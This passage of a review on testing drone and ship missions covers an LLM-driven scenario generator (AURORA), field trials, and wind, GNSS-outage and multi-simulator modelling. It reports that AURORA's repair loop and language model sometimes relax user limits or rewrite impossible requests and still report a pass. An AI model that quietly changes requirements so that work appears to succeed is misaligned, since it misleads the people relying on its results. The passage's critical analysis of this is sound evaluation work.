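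The language model fills in a structured specification rather than writing simulator code. It uses a database of measurements taken from the simulator, such as valid starting positions and vehicle sizes. Each value in the specification has a label showing whether the user stated it, the model inferred it or the software supplied a default.

Ordinary software then converts the specification into a *scenario graph*. Its nodes are the surroundings, vehicles, drone, radio links, events and success conditions, and its connections show which nodes depend on which. In a canyon version, the hiker's position would affect whether the camera sees the hiker, and a sighting would trigger a message to the rescuers. If the message never arrived, the software could trace the connections back to the sighting and the hiker's position, and leave the wind unchanged.

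AURORA looks for problems before it starts the simulators. It scores possible locations on four equally weighted criteria: whether the road suits the event, whether the drone has room to fly, whether it can see the ground vehicles and whether radio messages can get through. It compares the drone's route with a map of obstacle heights and moves any waypoint that is in the way. For timing, it writes the relation between two events *i* and *j* as

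*l* ≤ *t*ⱼ − *t*ᵢ ≤ *u*

where *l* and *u* are the shortest and longest permitted gaps. Suppose a canyon author wants the outage at least 180 seconds after the wind rises, the helicopter at most 120 seconds after the wind rises, and the outage before the helicopter. Each request is reasonable alone, but together they are impossible, and software can prove it without simulating a second of flight.

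A fixed program then runs the scenario. CARLA simulates the road traffic and AirSim the drone, and both advance on a shared clock. The program converts coordinates between the two simulators and corrects any drift between their clocks. It also waits for conditions to be met instead of using fixed delays. For example, the drone starts its route when it reaches its target altitude, not ten seconds after take-off.

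While the scenario runs, AURORA calculates a robustness margin for each condition. If the canyon drone had to stay 150 m from the helicopter and came within 138 m, its margin would be −12 m. A negative margin triggers a repair, which may change up to five numbers. The software estimates the effect of each possible change with a quick calculation of how everything would move, and looks for the change with the lowest cost:

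cost = max(0, ε − ρ) + λ · Σ *w*ⱼ |Δθⱼ| / *D*ⱼ

Here ρ is the worst margin after the change, and ε is the software's target margin. The first term is zero once ρ reaches ε. The second term penalizes departures from the original request. It divides each change Δθⱼ by the permitted range *D*ⱼ of that value, and the weight *w*ⱼ is higher for values that the user stated. The constant λ balances the two terms.

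Suppose the user asks the drone to stay within 30 m of the hiker, and the drone falls 36 m behind. The software could start the drone closer or raise the limit to 40 m. Starting closer carries a smaller penalty if the starting point was only a default. But the penalty only discourages the software from changing what the user asked for, so if nothing else works, it may relax the limit and report a pass.

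### What AURORA's tests found

Wu and colleagues wrote 200 requests with 904 labelled requirements and ran 50 of them from start to finish. Of those 50 requests, 40 described ordinary interactions, five were barely possible and five were impossible. They tested five language models in six configurations. In the first, the model wrote simulator code directly. The other five added, one at a time, the simulator's documentation, the database of measurements, the scenario graph with its fixed program, the checks before the run, and monitoring and repair.

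The table gives the main results as percentages of the 50 requests.

| Model | Direct code: finished | Graph and fixed program: finished | Graph and fixed program: silent failures | Full system: met every condition | Full system: silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42 | 100 | 42 | 76 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 100 | 58 | 64 | 36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70 | 100 | 50 | 70 | 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 | 100 | 34 | 84 | 14 |
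| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72 | 100 | 38 | 74 | 26 |

Documentation alone raised the completion rate of directly coded runs to between 68 and 94 per cent. The graph and fixed program raised the rate to 100 per cent with every model. On that measure, the labour problem is solved for this type of scenario, since an English sentence reliably produces a simulation that runs.

But between 34 and 58 per cent of those simulations were silent failures. All 50 requests finished, including the five impossible ones, so finishing is very weak evidence that the requested situation occurred. The directly coded runs may have had a higher or lower rate of silent failure, but Wu and colleagues couldn't check because they had no specification to compare those runs with.

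In one example, a drone was supposed to track a bus while a car received a warning about an encounter between the bus and a police vehicle. The warning arrived before the drone had caught up with the bus, so the run was only partly right.

Checks before the run made little consistent difference. With three models they increased the number of requests that met every condition, and with two they reduced it, in each case by one to five requests. Monitoring and repair raised the share that met every condition by 10 to 20 percentage points with all five models. Most of the improvement therefore came from watching what happened and trying again, which a more careful author couldn't have achieved by checking the text.

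A better language model wouldn't obviously solve the problem either. GPT-5.5 preserved every labelled requirement in its specifications but had the lowest success rate in the full system, below even the much older GPT-4o. However, each model also writes the conditions AURORA uses to judge its scenarios, so a model might score lower because it writes stricter conditions. None of the five models is among the strongest of December 2026, and newer ones could change the ranking.

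AURORA's success rates call for caution because the system can succeed by changing the request. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some repairs relaxed the limits and the language model sometimes rewrote an impossible request as a possible one. The full system finished at least 49 of the 50 requests with every model, so it must have run at least four of the five impossible ones, whether altered or not. Wu and colleagues recommend reading the success rate alongside the record of repairs. That brings a person back into the process, although reading a list of changed values is much quicker than building the scenario.

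The canyon mission would be difficult for the system in other ways too. Between take-off and landing, AURORA's drone can do one of three things: hover, track a target or follow waypoints. A search that turns into tracking once the drone finds the hiker would need two of them. Repairs worked well for positions, sequences and patrol routes but less well for conditional requests, in which one event has to trigger another. The canyon mission includes several conditional requests, such as leaving the northern half when it closes.

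Repairs would also take much longer. A typical repair took 194 to 249 seconds in the tests, mostly spent rerunning the simulation. If the canyon mission failed at touchdown and needed two more attempts, the repair would take an hour at real-time speed.

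## The case for field trials alongside simulation

Writing scenarios faster allows more simulated runs, but some researchers doubt that any number of runs is enough to validate a mission. Vierhauser, Meixner and Biffl (2024), in *Scenario-Based Field Testing of Drone Missions*, call purely simulated validation "inefficient and often infeasible" because drones, temperature, wind, light and visibility vary so much. A team would have to model each drone in each set of conditions and then check whether the models were accurate.

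Terrain adds to the problem because elevation data can leave out a ridge between two measured points, so a drone may fly much closer to the ground than its map shows (Russell Bernal, Petterson and colleagues, 2025, *Validating Terrain Models in Digital Twins for Trustworthy sUAS Operations*).

Hardware causes further differences between simulation and field trials. In *Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture*, the virtual sensors did not fully reproduce vibration or electromagnetic interference, and the engineers did not evaluate delays in the motor controllers. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026), the simulation showed that a drone swarm's safety software made its decisions independently of the software coordinating the swarm. But both ran on the same computer, so the test couldn't show that a hardware fault affecting one would leave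 the other unharmed.

Supporters of field trials still want simulation first. Jiang and colleagues put outdoor tests last and start them on private ground, such as a farm field or a fenced drone park, before moving to public places.

### A scenario for people to carry out

Vierhauser and colleagues typically need four to six people for a field test, including a mission commander who starts the mission, a backup pilot for emergencies, and a safety inspector who keeps the flight area clear. The developers they interviewed mostly worked from spreadsheets and shared documents, and one said information "easily gets lost".

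Their alternative, FiTS, describes a field test as a series of steps. Each step has a *Given* (what must be true before it starts), a *When* (what someone does) and a *Then* (what someone must confirm afterwards). The format comes from behaviour-driven development, a way of writing software tests in nearly ordinary language. The first row below follows one of their examples, and the others are invented for the canyon.

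| Given | When | Then | Who |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone is switched off | Switch it on and arm the motors | The drone is armed | Backup pilot |
| The drone is armed and the wind is 3–5 m/s | Start the search | The drone is airborne within 30 seconds | Mission commander |
| The drone is searching | Note the wind and the number of satellites every two minutes | The record has no gaps | Observer |

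FiTS makes data collection a separate type of step (as in the last row) so that the crew records conditions at the right moment. Steps can also have a priority and an expected duration. The planned app would show each person only their own steps whose *Given* is true. If a drone took too long to reach a waypoint, the app would alert the person responsible.

Vierhauser and colleagues evaluated only how well people could write such scenarios. They described a simple take-off in 21 steps, a synchronised take-off of three drones in 36, and a broader mission in 20, which grew to 92 tasks once they included exceptions and alternatives. Each scenario took 45 to 60 minutes to write. Three experienced drone developers liked the idea, though one warned that too many extra tasks could overwhelm the crew. The format can describe a field test, but the evaluation included no flights, so there is no evidence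 that it helps crews make fewer mistakes or find more faults.

Later work has added to this structure. For tests in dense urban environments, the *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) specifies the apparatus, the measurements, the procedure and the parameters testers may vary. Russell Bernal and colleagues link each step of a scenario to the errors that could affect it, such as a poor GPS position or a wrong camera angle, so the team has a list of likely causes when a step fails.

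### Wind, jamming and near misses

In a field trial, the scenario writer can no longer control when many of the events in the canyon scenario happen. A crew can measure the wind, for example, but can't make it rise to 11 m/s at minute 12.

The crew also cannot jam the satellite signal at minute 14, because the law forbids broadcasting interference on satellite-navigation frequencies. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) gives this ban as the reason field data are scarce. The main exception is Jammertest, an annual exercise in Andøya, Norway. According to *Low-Complexity Direct Geolocation of Terrestrial GNSS Jammers from Low Earth Orbit* (2026), researchers there know the exact position, power and waveform of every transmitter. *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025) describes test days of scripted scenarios with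 preset transmission power. A drone team could probably fit a 90-second outage into such a programme, but it would have to fly at Andøya rather than in the canyon where it intends to search.

Elsewhere, the crew could make the autopilot ignore its satellite receiver for 90 seconds. That would reproduce the loss of positioning but not the noisy or false positions that real interference can cause.

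Near-collisions are unsafe to stage, so in *Mixed Reality Testing for Maritime Vessels*, Piotrowski, Bokern and Steidel of DLR combine a real ship with simulated traffic. The boat in *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) sailed off Barbados among virtual obstacles. It had 29 near misses with an older avoidance method, once coming within 0.63 m of an obstacle, but none with the researchers' own method.

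The canyon crew could similarly send the drone position reports for a simulated helicopter. This would test whether the drone keeps its distance, but not whether its camera can spot a helicopter.

Even with these substitutes, a run will rarely match its specification exactly, so the scenario has to state how a run may deviate and still count as the same test. For navigation tasks in simulation, *AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) allows the drone to miss each waypoint by up to 2 m. Outdoor trials also need allowances for the conditions.

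These allowances are hard to choose. Suppose the canyon scenario accepts any headwind from 10 to 12 m/s at minute 20. A drone with a top speed of 15 m/s can cover between 180 and 300 m in the 60 seconds it has to leave the closed area. If it starts 250 m inside, it can escape in a 10 m/s wind but not in an 11 m/s wind. The same behaviour could therefore pass or fail depending on where the wind falls within the allowance.

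A better allowance would combine the two quantities. If *d* is the distance to the boundary and *w* the measured headwind, the scenario could require

45 s ≤ *d* / (15 − *w*) ≤ 55 s

so that leaving in time is always possible but never easy. At 11 m/s the drone would have to start 180 to 220 m inside the closed area, and at 10 m/s, 225 to 275 m inside. A run outside the range would be invalid, neither a pass nor a fail. The team should fix the range before flying, or it may be tempted to blame the wind for every failure.

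### The same task, simulated and real

Three recent studies allow a direct comparison. In *FlightDiffusion* (2025), a drone performed nine manoeuvres, such as landing and flying through a tunnel, 20 times each in simulation and in reality. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026), a drone raced on three tracks, first with real dynamics and simulated images, then entirely in the real world. In *Digital-physical testbed for ship autonomy studies in the Marine Cybernetics Laboratory basin* (2025), a model ship 1 m long had to visit the corners of a 3 m square and face a different way at each.

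| Task | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Nine drone manoeuvres, 180 runs in each setting | 62.8% succeeded | 61.7% succeeded |
| Three race tracks | 100% succeeded; laps of 3.5, 4.1 and 3.2 s | 100% succeeded; laps of 4.3, 5.0 and 3.7 s |
| Model ship at four corners | Completed; typical errors of 6 cm and 0.4° | Completed; typical errors of 18 cm and 4.3° |

The success rates in simulation and reality match well, but the other measurements don't. Real laps took 16 to 23 per cent longer than simulated ones. If the canyon drone's times differed by as much, a 50-second escape in simulation could take 61 seconds in reality and miss the deadline. The ship's position error tripled in reality and its heading error grew tenfold, mainly because the simulation left out how the thrusters respond and disturbances from the surroundings. Results from a 1 m model don't apply directly to a full-size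 ship either, because water flows differently around hulls of different sizes.

Comparisons of whole missions are much smaller. Astu and colleagues flew three missions that had passed in simulation, including a farm survey and a search that turned into tracking a person. They flew each one once, at reduced scale, in an open field about 100 m across, and all three succeeded. They don't claim this proves that success in simulation generally transfers to reality. Three successes in a row would still occur about 5 per cent of the time if each flight had only a 37 per cent chance of success.

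*Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested navigation software on a real 17-ton vessel. In simulation, the software had reached its goal in 93 per cent of runs on one map and 90 per cent on another. At sea, it steered around virtual coastlines and obstacles without a collision while taking account of real ships nearby. A version trained without random variation in currents and sensor readings steered rapidly back and forth at sea. The paper doesn't report how many trips the vessel made, so readers can't calculate a success rate at sea to compare with the simulated ones.

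### Failures that did not match

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) provides the clearest evidence about individual faults. Its tool, SaFUZZ, ran 11,160 simulated tests of a search-and-rescue drone system, varying factors such as the timing of a pilot's commands, the wind and the GPS noise. The researchers grouped the failures into 11 cases, three of which were false alarms caused by a gap in the rules for judging the runs.

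They then tried to reproduce six of the remaining eight cases with a real drone, and four recurred. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and continuing its mission, and the pilot had to take over to prevent a crash. They didn't fly the last two of the eight, because they couldn't easily control the GPS conditions for one and the other risked a crash.

The two failures that did not recur both involved a *geofence*, a virtual boundary that the autopilot enforces. In simulation, the drone crossed the boundary and then ignored the pilot's command to take control or responded to it late, but the real drone obeyed. A canyon team that used a geofence to close the northern half could therefore spend days fixing a fault that exists only in the simulator.

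The sample is also very small, and four out of six is compatible with a true recurrence rate anywhere from about 30 to 90 per cent. Because the flights tested only failures found in simulation, the result doesn't show how often a drone that passes in simulation would fail outdoors.

Russell Bernal and colleagues tested a mission in which one drone had to detect a person and send the coordinates to a second drone, and both then had to turn towards the person. The test passed repeatedly when the real onboard computers controlled simulated drones. In the field, messages arrived with different delays and some got lost, so the team had to change the code. On another day, poor satellite geometry made a drone fly so far to the left that it almost hit trees. Errors in locating a person exceeded 10 m in these tests, and an error that large could send rescuers in a canyon to the wrong ledge.

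High scores in simulation offer limited protection against such surprises. In *ClearNav* (2026), an older control method succeeded in 90.3 per cent of 2,304 simulated flights, but on a real course it grazed the safety net or flew straight into it. Simulation was a better guide to real failures in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026). Of 17 real flights, 14 succeeded, and both crashes in the most crowded arena happened in cluttered pockets, where simulated flights had also tended to fail.

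A single agreement rate can hide these differences. *SimFusion* (2026) compares a simple and a detailed car simulator, which gave the same verdict in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3 per cent for another. But most of that agreement came from scenarios in which nothing went wrong, and both simulators produced a failure in only 1.7 per cent of all scenarios. Teams should therefore report both how often simulated failures recur outdoors and how often scenarios that pass in simulation fail outdoors.

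### Thirty thousand flights

Simulation's defenders can reply that field trials rarely include the combinations that matter most. Suppose the canyon's wind rise and positioning loss coincide by chance in 1 flight in 1,000. To see the combination 30 times, a team would need on average

30 ÷ (1/1,000) = 30,000 flights

If two events coincide in one mission in 1,000, observing the combination 30 times would take 30,000 missions on average. At 30 minutes each, those missions would take 15,000 flying hours, or 15 years for a crew that flew eight a day, 250 days a year. Even after 1,000 missions, there would be a 37 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the combination had never occurred. In simulation, testers can schedule both events in every run and finish 30 runs in 15 hours at real-time speed.

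Even if the drone copes with all thirty occurrences, the team can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that it fails in fewer than about one in ten such cases, because a drone that failed 9.5 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of coping with all thirty (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Reducing that limit to one in a hundred would take about 300 occurrences without a failure, or 300,000 flights.

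Testing many combinations of conditions in field trials is just as impractical. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a flight in which a drone takes off, visits two waypoints and returns. Varying the wind, the boundary settings and the pilot's actions gave about 160,524 versions of the test. At ten minutes each, flying them all would take three years without a break. SaFUZZ ran 45 tests an hour on one computer, and at that rate would need about five months.

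*Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) reports simulated tests of ships in 4,049 critical traffic scenarios. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes software designed to search for encounters that end in a collision, which no crew could do safely with real ships.

The SaFUZZ results support this reply, but they show the value of systematic search rather than of simulation alone. In 18 months, the tested system's developers found only one of the failures that SaFUZZ later identified, despite hundreds of real flights and thousands of hours of simulation.

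The estimate of 30,000 flights also depends on the crew waiting for the combination to occur by chance. A crew could instead fly on days when the forecast predicts rising wind, and make the autopilot ignore its satellite receiver two minutes after the wind reaches 11 m/s. If the wind rose as required on one such flight in ten, 30 occurrences would take about 300 flights, or 38 days at eight flights a day. That is feasible for one important combination but not for thousands, so a team still needs simulation to choose which combinations to fly.

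## Whether simulators can reproduce changing conditions

A team can use simulation to choose which combinations to fly only if the simulator reproduces them realistically. Agrawal and colleagues consider current simulators' support for wind and degraded satellite positioning inadequate. The remedy depends on the cause. A better scenario language won't help if simulators don't model the physics, but if they do and each one needs different commands, a shared language or an automatic translator could solve much of the problem.

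Engineers can use existing simulators to raise the wind at minute 12 or cut off satellite positioning for 90 seconds, so the difficulty with these changes lies in commands and connections. But the usual settings don't include the physics for some effects that depend on the shape of the terrain, such as eddies behind a ridge or satellite signals that bounce off a cliff.

### From steady wind to eddies

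The simplest wind model is one vector that applies everywhere. The simulator subtracts the wind **w** from the drone's velocity over the ground **v** to get its velocity through the air. The drag is then

*D* = ½ ρ *C* *A* |**v** − **w**|²

where ρ is the density of the air, *A* is the drone's frontal area and *C* depends on its shape. A hovering drone isn't moving over the ground, so its airspeed equals the wind speed. When the canyon wind rises from 4 to 11 m/s, the drag grows by a factor of (11/4)², or about 7.6. The drone has to lean into the wind to stay in place. If it leaned 2 degrees at 4 m/s, it would have to lean about 15 degrees at 11 m/s, which leaves less thrust for climbing and points a fixed camera in a different direction.

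Real wind also fluctuates. *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering* adds gusts to a steady wind by passing random numbers through a filter. The filter gives the gusts a *Dryden spectrum*, a standard description of how much turbulence varies at each frequency. For gusts along the direction of flight, the usual formula is

Φ(ω) = (2σ²*L* / π*V*) · 1 / (1 + (*L*ω/*V*)²)

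Here ω is the frequency in radians per second, σ is the standard deviation of the gust speed, *L* is the typical size of the gusts and *V* is the airspeed. Adding up Φ over all frequencies gives σ², the total variance.

Half of that variance comes from frequencies below *V*/*L*. At an airspeed *V* of 11 m/s and with an illustrative *L* of 180 m, these fluctuations take more than about 100 seconds per cycle. Such slow changes are hard to tell from a steady wind in a ten-second test, but over a 30-minute search they can push the drone in both directions.

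Gusts affect a drone's control more than they affect its average drag. If the wind has a mean speed of 11 m/s and a standard deviation σ of 2 m/s, the average drag on a hovering drone is only about 3 per cent higher than in a steady 11 m/s wind, since the average squared wind speed is 11² + 2². But a gust two standard deviations above the mean reaches 15 m/s and raises the drag by 86 per cent. Because 15 m/s is also the canyon drone's top speed, a drone trying to leave the closed area upwind would stop moving over the ground.

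The Dryden model still simulates the air beside a cliff as if it were over a field. Engineers use computational fluid dynamics to reproduce how wind speeds up in a narrow gap or swirls behind a ridge. This method divides the air into cells and solves the equations of flow around the terrain. The simulator can then look up the wind at the drone's position.

Storing such a wind field is easy because a canyon 2 km long, 300 m wide and 200 m deep contains only 120,000 cells of 10 m each, with three wind components per cell. Calculating the field takes much more work. A team might roughly rescale one field from a wind speed of 4 m/s to 11 m/s, but a change of direction would need a new calculation because the eddies would form in different places. Cells of 10 m also smooth out smaller eddies, which the team would have to add back as random turbulence.

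### Four ways to request a wind

OpenSCENARIO provides two numbers for wind, a speed and a horizontal direction. Several simulators accept much more detail.

The flight simulator X-Plane describes wind in layers (*XPLMWeatherInfoWinds_t*), each with an altitude, a speed, a direction, a gust speed, a shear angle and a turbulence ratio. A translator from OpenSCENARIO would have to supply four of these six values itself. It would also have to convert gusts to a total speed, so gusts of 5 m/s on top of an 11 m/s wind become 16.

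Parrot's Sphinx, a simulator for the company's own drones, lets engineers write separate formulas for the wind's strength, direction and vertical angle, according to Parrot's *Wind*. A filter makes a new mean wind build up gradually, an effect the canyon scenario could only imitate in OpenSCENARIO with a series of small steps. Sphinx can also vary the mean wind with height above the ground and the roughness of the terrain, though this doesn't produce eddies behind a particular ridge. An answer in *How to generate wind with the Sphinx* gives a command that replaces a formula, so a script could change the wind partway through a run.

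ArduPilot's simulator sets wind through named parameters. *Using Simulation Parameters to Control the Simulation* shows the commands for a 10 m/s wind from the south (180 degrees). *SITL.cpp*, the source file that defines the simulator's settings, also includes parameters for the wind's random variation, vertical direction and change with height.

The wind profile is easy to overlook. In a 2024 version of the file, the wind by default reaches full strength only at 60 m, and below that its speed is proportional to the square root of height. A drone searching at 40 m in a nominal 11 m/s wind would meet only about 9 m/s, which would cut its drag by a third. An engineer who copied the correct wind speed from the scenario would still get an easier test than intended.

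In PX4 simulations with Gazebo, wind may not affect the drone. Gazebo has its own wind system, which can add random noise. In *Wind Effects in Gazebo*, PX4 user MM345 described setting a wind of 2 m/s during a simulation. Gazebo reported the new value, but the drone showed no effect. Someone replied that the new Gazebo simulation didn't yet support wind and that developers were working on it.

Another user had the same problem with PX4's ready-made "windy" world. In *Unable to simulate wind via make px4_sitl gz_x500_windy*, the simulation started normally, but the drone hovered perfectly still. The user posted a solution, but a team that didn't check for the fault would have recorded a pass in strong wind without testing in any wind. Comparing the drone's lean with and without wind would expose the error.

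The older version, Gazebo Classic, could do this better. PX4's *Gazebo Simulation* gives instructions for adding a wind plugin and setting a mean wind speed. *Evaluation of a weather plugin in Gazebo* tested how that plugin affected a simulated drone's stability, tilt and speed, and found the plugin satisfactory for such flights. Changing the wind during a flight still required extra code, according to a reply in *Change the wind speed when the gazebo environment is running*.

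Simulators can already model the physics of a steady or gradually rising wind. A shared definition of the wind would help only if it specified details such as the height at which the wind blows at 11 m/s, and if each simulator's developers checked that the wind moved the vehicle.

### What "no GPS" can mean

A scenario that says "satellite positioning fails at 14:00" could mean at least four things, which need very different models.

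| Fault | What the control software receives | What the simulator has to model |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver off | No position | A switch |
| Bad readings | A late, noisy or shifted position | The size and timing of the errors |
| Reflections | A position with errors that depend on the place | The terrain and the satellites' positions |
| Jamming or deception | No position, a poor one or a convincing false one | The hostile transmitter and the receiver's response |

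Switching off the GPS receiver takes one command in ArduPilot, but that command has changed. The 2024 source file has a parameter `GPS_DISABLE`, which users set to 1 for an outage. In the current documentation, the parameter is `SIM_GPS1_ENABLE`, which users set to 0. An old test script would need the new parameter name and the opposite value. The team also has to use the normal position estimator, because ArduPilot's "perfect" estimator for simulations copies the true position and is unaffected by an outage.

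The same source file has settings for late readings, lost data, fewer visible satellites and a fixed position offset. Its noise setting changes only the altitude. Engineers can combine these settings to produce many kinds of bad reading, but they have to decide when and where each error occurs.

Reflections make that decision difficult. A satellite receiver works out its distance from each satellite from the signal's travel time. If the signal bounces off a vertical wall directly behind the receiver, it travels an extra distance of

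2*d* · cos *e*

where *d* is the distance to the wall and *e* is the satellite's angle above the horizon. A drone 50 m from the canyon wall would receive such a signal from a satellite at 60 degrees after a detour of 50 m. If the opposite wall blocked the direct signal, the receiver would place that satellite 50 m too far away. The effect on the drone's position would depend on the other satellites.

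While a drone stays near a wall, the reflected signal keeps causing an error in the same direction. Random noise is a poor substitute for this error because noise tends to average out. ArduPilot lists no setting that calculates such errors from the terrain, so the scenario writer would have to calculate them separately and enter them as changing offsets.

Jamming also depends on location. In open space, a jammer's received power falls with the square of the distance, and a ridge can block the signal entirely. A jammer at the mouth of the canyon might affect only part of the search area. ArduPilot's jamming setting turns jamming on or off but has no transmitter position, so it can't by itself simulate a drone escaping the interference by flying behind a ridge.

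Specialised equipment can model the radio signals themselves. Safran's *Advanced GNSS Jamming with a GSG-8* describes a simulator that generates satellite and jamming signals and lets engineers change the jammer during a run. Safran's *Adding Jamming and Spoofing to a GNSS Simulation* describes feeding false satellite signals to a real receiver, and cautions that some receivers may have to lose the genuine signal before they accept the false one. Feeding a receiver false signals is much closer to real deception than overwriting a position in software. However, a real receiver works in real time, so the team can't speed up a 30-minute mission.

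The effects of interference can also outlast the interference. *Spoofing simulation* (Heinlin, 2026) describes an airline-training simulator that added jamming and deception in June 2026. It sets position and time errors separately, and one of its status messages covers an aircraft that has left the affected zone but still has the wrong position. In the canyon, the drone's position might still be wrong after the jammer stopped at 15:30. A simulator that only switches jamming on and off would miss that risk.

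### Seven minutes without satellites

*Implementation and Software-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Trans-Domain Digital Twin Architecture* (November 2026) tested the simplest of these faults, the absence of satellite positioning, on a simulated Phoenix, a small aircraft that takes off vertically. The simulated aircraft flew 2.4 km near Boulder, Colorado, in a little over seven minutes. Without satellite positioning, its navigation software relied on motion sensors, a compass, air pressure and airspeed. The study didn't test radio jamming or deception.

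The aircraft landed in all three full-route sessions, but it had to finish within 25 m of the destination to pass.

| Session | Distance from destination | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November | 21.61 m | Pass |
| 5 November | 7.27 m | Pass |
| 6 November | 31.62 m | Fail |

The sessions weren't repeats under matched conditions and included no paired flights with and without wind, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the weather, software changes or chance.

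On the third flight, the software estimated that the aircraft had landed 6 m from its destination. The position error had passed 10 m after 247 seconds and 20 m after 360 seconds, so it was growing roughly with the square of the time. At that rate, the error would have been between 1 and 2 m after the first 90 seconds, so a short test would have made the navigation look very accurate.

The software's own consistency check did not reveal the position error. In 95 per cent of cases, the software's predictions were within 1.3 cm of its later position estimates, while the true position error was within 27 m in the same percentage of cases. The predictions and estimates relied on the same sensors, so they could agree while both were wrong. Only the simulator's separate record of the true position revealed the error.

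Wind makes this kind of navigation harder because an airspeed sensor can't measure speed over the ground. A drone that relied on airspeed alone and misjudged the wind by 1 m/s would drift 90 m during the canyon's 90-second outage. In the canyon, the wind rises two minutes before the outage, so the drone has time to measure the new wind using satellite positioning. It couldn't do this if the wind rose during the outage. A simulator that can change only one condition at a time can't test how the order of these events affects the drone.

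The Phoenix's weather model calculated local wind from terrain data and roughly estimated the wind's vertical component, but the study could confirm only that the horizontal wind reached the flight simulator. As with PX4 and Gazebo, a detailed model in one program is of little use if another program doesn't apply its results.

Battery results were even less certain. For the third flight, the simulated battery monitor put energy use at 58.52 watt-hours, while the aircraft model put it at 9.75. Neither figure came from a real battery. The monitor reported an empty battery during the run, but the aircraft kept flying because the controller didn't take the battery into account. A requirement to land with 20 per cent charge would be meaningless until the team had decided which model to trust.

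### Moving water and ships that react

A current acts much like wind, adding its own velocity to the boat's velocity through the water. If the survey boat travels through the water at 2 m/s and a 0.8 m/s current crosses its survey line, the boat has to point 24 degrees into the current to stay on the line. Its speed along the line falls to about 1.8 m/s.

Waves need more detail. The simplest model is a moving sine curve, while a more realistic sea adds together many waves of different lengths and directions. In deep water, the length λ determines the speed:

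speed = √(*g*λ / 2π)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A 10 m wave therefore travels at about 4 m/s.

The source file for ArduPilot's simulated sailboat has settings for waves and for the direction and speed of the tide. The default wave is 10 m long and travels at 0.5 m/s, so it would pass a stationary boat every 20 seconds, while a real wave of that length would pass every 2.5 seconds. The engineer can correct the speed, but the simulator accepts combinations of wavelength and speed that don't occur in real water.

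In the older version of VRX, a boat simulator that runs in Gazebo, engineers set the wind in a file and list each object it affects, according to VRX's *Changing the Wind* (2023). If they forgot to list the survey boat being tested, the fishing boats would drift in the wind but the survey boat would stay on course.

Simulated ships also have to react to the vessel under test. In many maritime tests, the other ships replay recorded tracks or sail in straight lines, so they don't respond when that vessel turns. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (ISM) provides simulated ships that follow the main collision-avoidance rules. Its role is similar to that of driver models in car simulators, but it has to create a path because the open sea has no lanes.

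At every step, an ISM ship checks whether it could collide with another vessel and which rule applies. It may have to turn right in a head-on encounter, pass behind a crossing ship, overtake at a safe distance, or keep its course and speed because the other ship must give way. In a head-on encounter, a simulated 175 m container ship turns about 46 degrees to the right. It holds that course for at least 200 m and until there is no longer a risk of collision, then runs parallel until the other ship is 350 m behind. The model represents this manoeuvre as waypoints. A separate controller steers towards them, planning 90 seconds ahead within the ship's limits on turning and acceleration.

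The researchers tested a container ship and a tanker in 4,049 critical scenarios:

| Traffic | Scenarios | Collisions: container ship / tanker | Followed all four rules: container ship / tanker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ISM ships | 2,000 | 0% / 0% | 94.9% / 83.4% |
| One ISM ship and one that doesn't react | 2,000 | 2.8% / 4.1% | 95.4% / 91.3% |
| One ISM ship and a recorded ship | 49 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

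The first row is good evidence that ISM ships can avoid each other when two meet. The last row is weaker evidence, because 49 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6 per cent. The scenarios in that row came from real traffic off the US coast, and a month of data yielded only 49 suitable encounters.

In the mixed traffic, every collision happened when the other ship should have given way and the ISM ship kept its course. The model has no emergency manoeuvre for this situation, while a real crew may act to avoid the collision. If the survey boat failed to give way, a test with ISM traffic would reveal the mistake but might exaggerate how often it leads to a collision.

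The model wouldn't yet suit the harbour mission. It covers only power-driven ships on the open sea, not working fishing boats, which follow different rules. Its ships always move in the direction they point, with no sideways drift from wind, waves or currents. The tide would therefore push the survey boat off course but not the ships around it.

### Joining simulators

Few simulators cover every vehicle in a mixed mission. CARLA has no drones and AirSim has little traffic, so systems such as AURORA run both. Simulators that run together have to exchange messages and keep the time and the position of every object consistent.

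*Can Aerial VLA Models Cooperate?* (Zeng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the timing problem by comparing separate and shared simulator clocks in 100 matched tests of a drone and a ground vehicle. When CARLA and AirSim ran separately, readings from the two vehicles were 12.4 milliseconds apart on average and 34 at most. Sharing one clock eliminated the difference and reduced the standard deviation of the cooperation score from 0.143 to 0.028, a factor of 5.1. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a team with separate clocks would need about 26 times as many runs (5.1²) to estimate an average score equally well.

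Whether a few milliseconds matter depends on the test. A drone flying at 15 m/s moves half a metre in 34 milliseconds. That distance could spoil a test of landing on a moving truck, but would hardly affect a check that the canyon drone stays 150 m from a helicopter.

CARLA and AirSim both run on the game engine Unreal, which allows only one program to control a simulated world. *CARLA-Air* (Zeng, Wen and Zhang, 2026) combines the two simulators by leaving CARLA in control and adding AirSim's drone as an ordinary object. It changes only about 35 lines of CARLA's own code, and existing programs for either simulator still work.

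They also had to convert positions. CARLA measures in centimetres with the vertical axis pointing up, while AirSim measures in metres with the axis pointing down. If (*x*, *y*, *z*) is a position in CARLA relative to a shared origin, its position in AirSim is

(*x*/100, *y*/100, −*z*/100)

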